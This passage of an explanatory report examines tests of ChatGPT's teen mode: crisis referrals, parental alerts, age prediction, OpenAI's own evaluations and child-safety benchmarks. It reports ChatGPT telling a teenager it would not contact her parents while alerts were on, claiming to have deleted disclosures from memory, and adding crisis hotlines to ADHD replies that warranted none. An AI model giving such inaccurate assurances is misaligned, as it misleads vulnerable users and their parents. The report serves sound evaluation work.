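| A specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| A trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
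| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The claim that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals comes from the fourth row. It missed almost as many before the launch, and the change from 77% to 74% is about six replies. A difference that small could easily be chance, because the same prompt can get a different answer on another day. The drops for hotlines and professionals, about 20 replies each, are less likely to be chance. Even so, the evidence that ChatGPT misses many referrals is much stronger than the evidence that teen mode made it worse.

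The average for hotlines also combines very different results by subject:

| Subject | Hotline named before | Hotline named after |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

A depressed teenager who is in no immediate danger may be better off with a doctor's appointment than a hotline, so the drop from 63% to 3% is less alarming than it looks. The drop for suicide and self-harm is harder to excuse. In both rounds, 88% of replies on those topics named some resource, but fewer in the second round named one that a teenager could call that night.

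ChatGPT also suggested crisis resources when they weren't needed. The psychiatrists judged that none of the 30 prompts about ADHD warranted a crisis resource, but ChatGPT included one in 27 of its replies to them.

Replies were about half as long after the launch, which may explain several of these changes, because a shorter reply has less room for a phone number. Almost every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question before the launch, often to check whether the teenager was safe at that moment, but only 13% did afterwards. The replies also became harder to read, rising from about an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level on matched prompts, and used words such as "electrolytes" that a frightened 13-year-old may not know.

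In one exchange, a tester described several sleepless days and hearing voices, then said it had been a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, but also suggested talking to an adult. The Youth AI Safety Institute argues that a request like this should count as a warning sign. That seems right, since children who disclose something serious often take it back. OpenAI's separate safety summary might have remained after the deletion, but a tester cannot check.

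*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response to the criticism about referrals: its own, much larger dataset shows an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18 users over the same period. Both claims could be true, because the number of hotlines displayed would rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT after the summer holidays, or if it showed more hotlines to people asking about ADHD. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would have to publish the share of real crises in which ChatGPT displayed a hotline.

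The comparison also can't isolate the effect of teen mode, because OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, in the middle of the second round. The institute acknowledges that it can't separate changes to the model from changes to the settings.

### None, two or four parental alerts

Press reports gave different counts of the alerts that testers received as "parents". Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) led with two. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, who works with the institute, gave four, and also wrote that new accounts produced none. All three counts are correct, because they describe different tests:

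| Test | Prompts | Warranted a crisis resource | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linked 13-year-old's account, before launch | 990 | 541 | 2 |
| Another linked 13-year-old's account, after launch | 450 | 251 | 2 |
| More than a dozen new linked accounts | Chats of up to an hour | All contained explicit disclosures | 0 |

Alerts are better judged by crisis than by prompt, because a parent needs only one alert about a crisis, not one for every prompt. By that measure, that account did fairly well after the launch. It produced two alerts in 450 prompts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of testing on the subject. Before the launch, the alerts came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure.

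The alerts still had two faults. They didn't give the time of the conversation, so parents couldn't tell whether their child had written the message that evening or the day before. Parents also received no further alerts while the tester kept writing about the same subjects, so they might have thought the danger was over.

The results from the new accounts are more serious. The Youth AI Safety Institute invented four teenagers, aged 13 to 17: one with suicidal thoughts, one who harmed herself and two with eating disorders. Testers played each of them in conversations lasting from under five minutes to 45 minutes, and played two of them for an hour. The testers disclosed the crisis in the first few exchanges, but no parent got an alert. In one conversation, ChatGPT assured the teenager that it wouldn't contact her parents, although alerts were switched on. She would have had good reason to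 feel deceived if an alert had followed.

An OpenAI spokesperson objected that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active, because linking two accounts takes time. The company told Tech Times UK that it first checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult or "a bad actor". This can take several hours, though it is often faster. OpenAI says it has committed to sending alerts in under an hour once the accounts are linked, the same goal it set for adults' trusted contacts.

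The identity check is sensible, but OpenAI explained the delay only after the tests, when it told the institute to allow about three hours and updated its help page. The institute stands by its conclusion after rechecking its accounts and finding that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer.

How much a lack of alerts reveals depends on how many accounts had been linked for long enough, which the institute doesn't report. Suppose OpenAI's system has a 50% chance of sending an alert for each such account. With two accounts, it would send no alerts a quarter of the time by chance. With six, that would happen less than 2% of the time, so a lack of alerts would be strong evidence that the system doesn't work as OpenAI describes.

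The institute concludes that alerts depend on weeks of worrying history rather than on how serious a message is. Its tests can't establish that, because the accounts that produced alerts both had a longer history and had been linked for longer. The suicide alert after the launch also came from a test on 28 August, only three days after the second round began, so either testers had already been using that account or its history was shorter than "weeks". A better test would link new accounts, leave them for two days and only then disclose a crisis.

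If OpenAI is right, a parent who links the accounts because of an urgent worry may have no protection that night. If the institute is right, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year could disclose a crisis for the first time without anyone at home finding out. The institute says that in its reviews of mental health apps made for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

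### Trying to look thirteen

In the age test, testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then behaved like young teenagers. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and getting lifts from parents. Eventually they wrote outright that they were 13. ChatGPT repeated the age, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to teen mode.

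OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals rather than on a stated age alone, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. A seven-day test therefore can't show that the system would never have identified the user as a minor. The testers' behaviour may also have made a correct prediction less likely, because a thousand prompts in a week is more than 140 a day, and few real 13-year-olds use ChatGPT that much.

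Waiting for several signals protects adults from being misclassified, which is a reasonable aim, but two weeks is a long time for a child to spend on an adult account. OpenAI says it adds some protections during the wait, though they are weaker than those in teen mode. The Youth AI Safety Institute saw no change in content safeguards on its accounts. Responding to age cues within the chat would help most during this period.

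### OpenAI's own evaluations

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had added tests for under-18 users to its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes six of these tests, covering self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, emotional reliance, gore, and a combined test for age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. GPT-6 Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on all six, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on the combined test. OpenAI attributes the improvement partly to now teaching the model the rules for minors during post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned to predict text.

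The card also covers conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger isn't clear from any single message. GPT-6 Astra improved on these too, and OpenAI tested it with and without notes on risk from other chats.

In September, OpenAI reported progress while the institute found fewer referrals, but they were mostly testing different things. OpenAI tested whether the model keeps to the limits for teenagers and avoids replies that raise the risk. A kind, harmless reply to a suicidal girl could well pass such a test without containing a phone number. The institute also found that ChatGPT was good at withholding harmful content, so the two agree on that point.

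OpenAI took many of the test cases from real use and chose some of the hardest, and it warns that the scores don't show how often failures happen in ordinary chats. The scores are therefore useful for comparing two models but not for telling a parent how safe either one is. OpenAI also decides what counts as a pass. In October 2025, it described using language models to grade replies in its tests of sensitive conversations. These graders can score thousands of replies consistently, but they won't mark a reply down for leaving out a crisis hotline unless their instructions require one.

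### The first figures on teenagers' use

On the day the institute published its assessment, OpenAI released its first figures on how teenagers use ChatGPT, alongside new study tools, in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. Teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

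The average is reassuring about most teenagers but reveals little about the few who worry clinicians. If 98 of 100 teenagers used ChatGPT for 11 minutes a day and the other two used it for three hours, the average would be just over 14 minutes, but those two would account for a quarter of the total time. ChatGPT was once reported to have about 100 million users under 18, and 2% of them would be two million people. The statistics presumably also exclude teenagers whom OpenAI mistakes for adults.

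OpenAI also reported that nearly half of teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes of a break reminder, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters story. OpenAI presents this as evidence that its nudges work, but many of those chats would have ended anyway, so the figure means little without a comparison group. OpenAI could create one by delaying the reminder for a random group of teenagers and counting how many stopped in the same five minutes.

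Across nearly 2,000 prompts in teen mode, the Youth AI Safety Institute counted only two reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. None appeared when testers split three-hour sessions among several chats. The timer seems to restart with each new chat, so a heavy user could easily miss the reminder. Such restarts could also put ChatGPT in breach of California's three-hour reminder rule, if the rule applies to it.

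### Benchmarks with fixed questions

Posing as a teenager for weeks is slow and tests only one product. A benchmark is easy to repeat because it uses the same list of prompts for many models. *Safe-Child-LLM*, by Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), has 200 prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, divided between children aged 7 to 12 and teenagers aged 13 to 17. People labelled the replies and scored refusals on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers found serious failures in their tests of models that included versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Grok.

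*SproutBench*, by Xing, Wei and colleagues (2025), has 1,283 prompts for three age groups from early childhood to 18. It covers emotional dependence and the copying of dangerous behaviour, which general harm tests often leave out. The researchers tested 47 models, and those that scored higher for interactivity tended to score lower for age-appropriateness. This fits the worry that an engaging chatbot may not be good for a child.

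Companies have since replaced the leading models in both studies, so their scores are outdated. The questions can still be useful for testing a model's answers, but neither benchmark tests whether a service recognises a minor's account or tells a parent about a crisis.

### What an adult with a script can't measure

Adults write these prompts, and they know what they are trying to find out. The institute's testers disclosed a crisis plainly and kept returning to it, but real children are often much less direct. A service could therefore do well on every scripted disclosure and still miss most real ones. It could also do better with real teenagers than with testers if its software uses months of a user's ordinary behaviour, which a test account doesn't have.

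The choice of prompts can decide the result as well. These examples apply the institute's hotline rates for depression and substance use to two invented groups of 100 messages:

| Messages in the group | Hotline named before | Hotline named after |
|---|---|---|
| 60 about depression, 40 about substance use | 39% | 25% |
| 20 about depression, 80 about substance use | 16% | 47% |

ChatGPT behaves identically in both rows, but it seems to have got much worse in the first and much better in the second. Which row is closer to the truth depends on what teenagers in crisis actually write about, and only OpenAI has that information. The company could publish the mix of subjects without revealing anyone's messages, and outside testers could then weight their results to match.

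Even a perfectly representative test would measure replies and alerts, not what happens to the child. Naming a hotline in 95% of replies doesn't help if nobody calls, and a reply that names none may still persuade a boy to wake his father for help. To find out what happens, researchers would have to follow real teenagers, with their consent, after the conversation ends. They couldn't ethically withhold help from half of them, but they could compare two good replies to see which more often leads a teenager to talk to someone. For example, one reply could give a hotline number and the other could first ask who else is at home.
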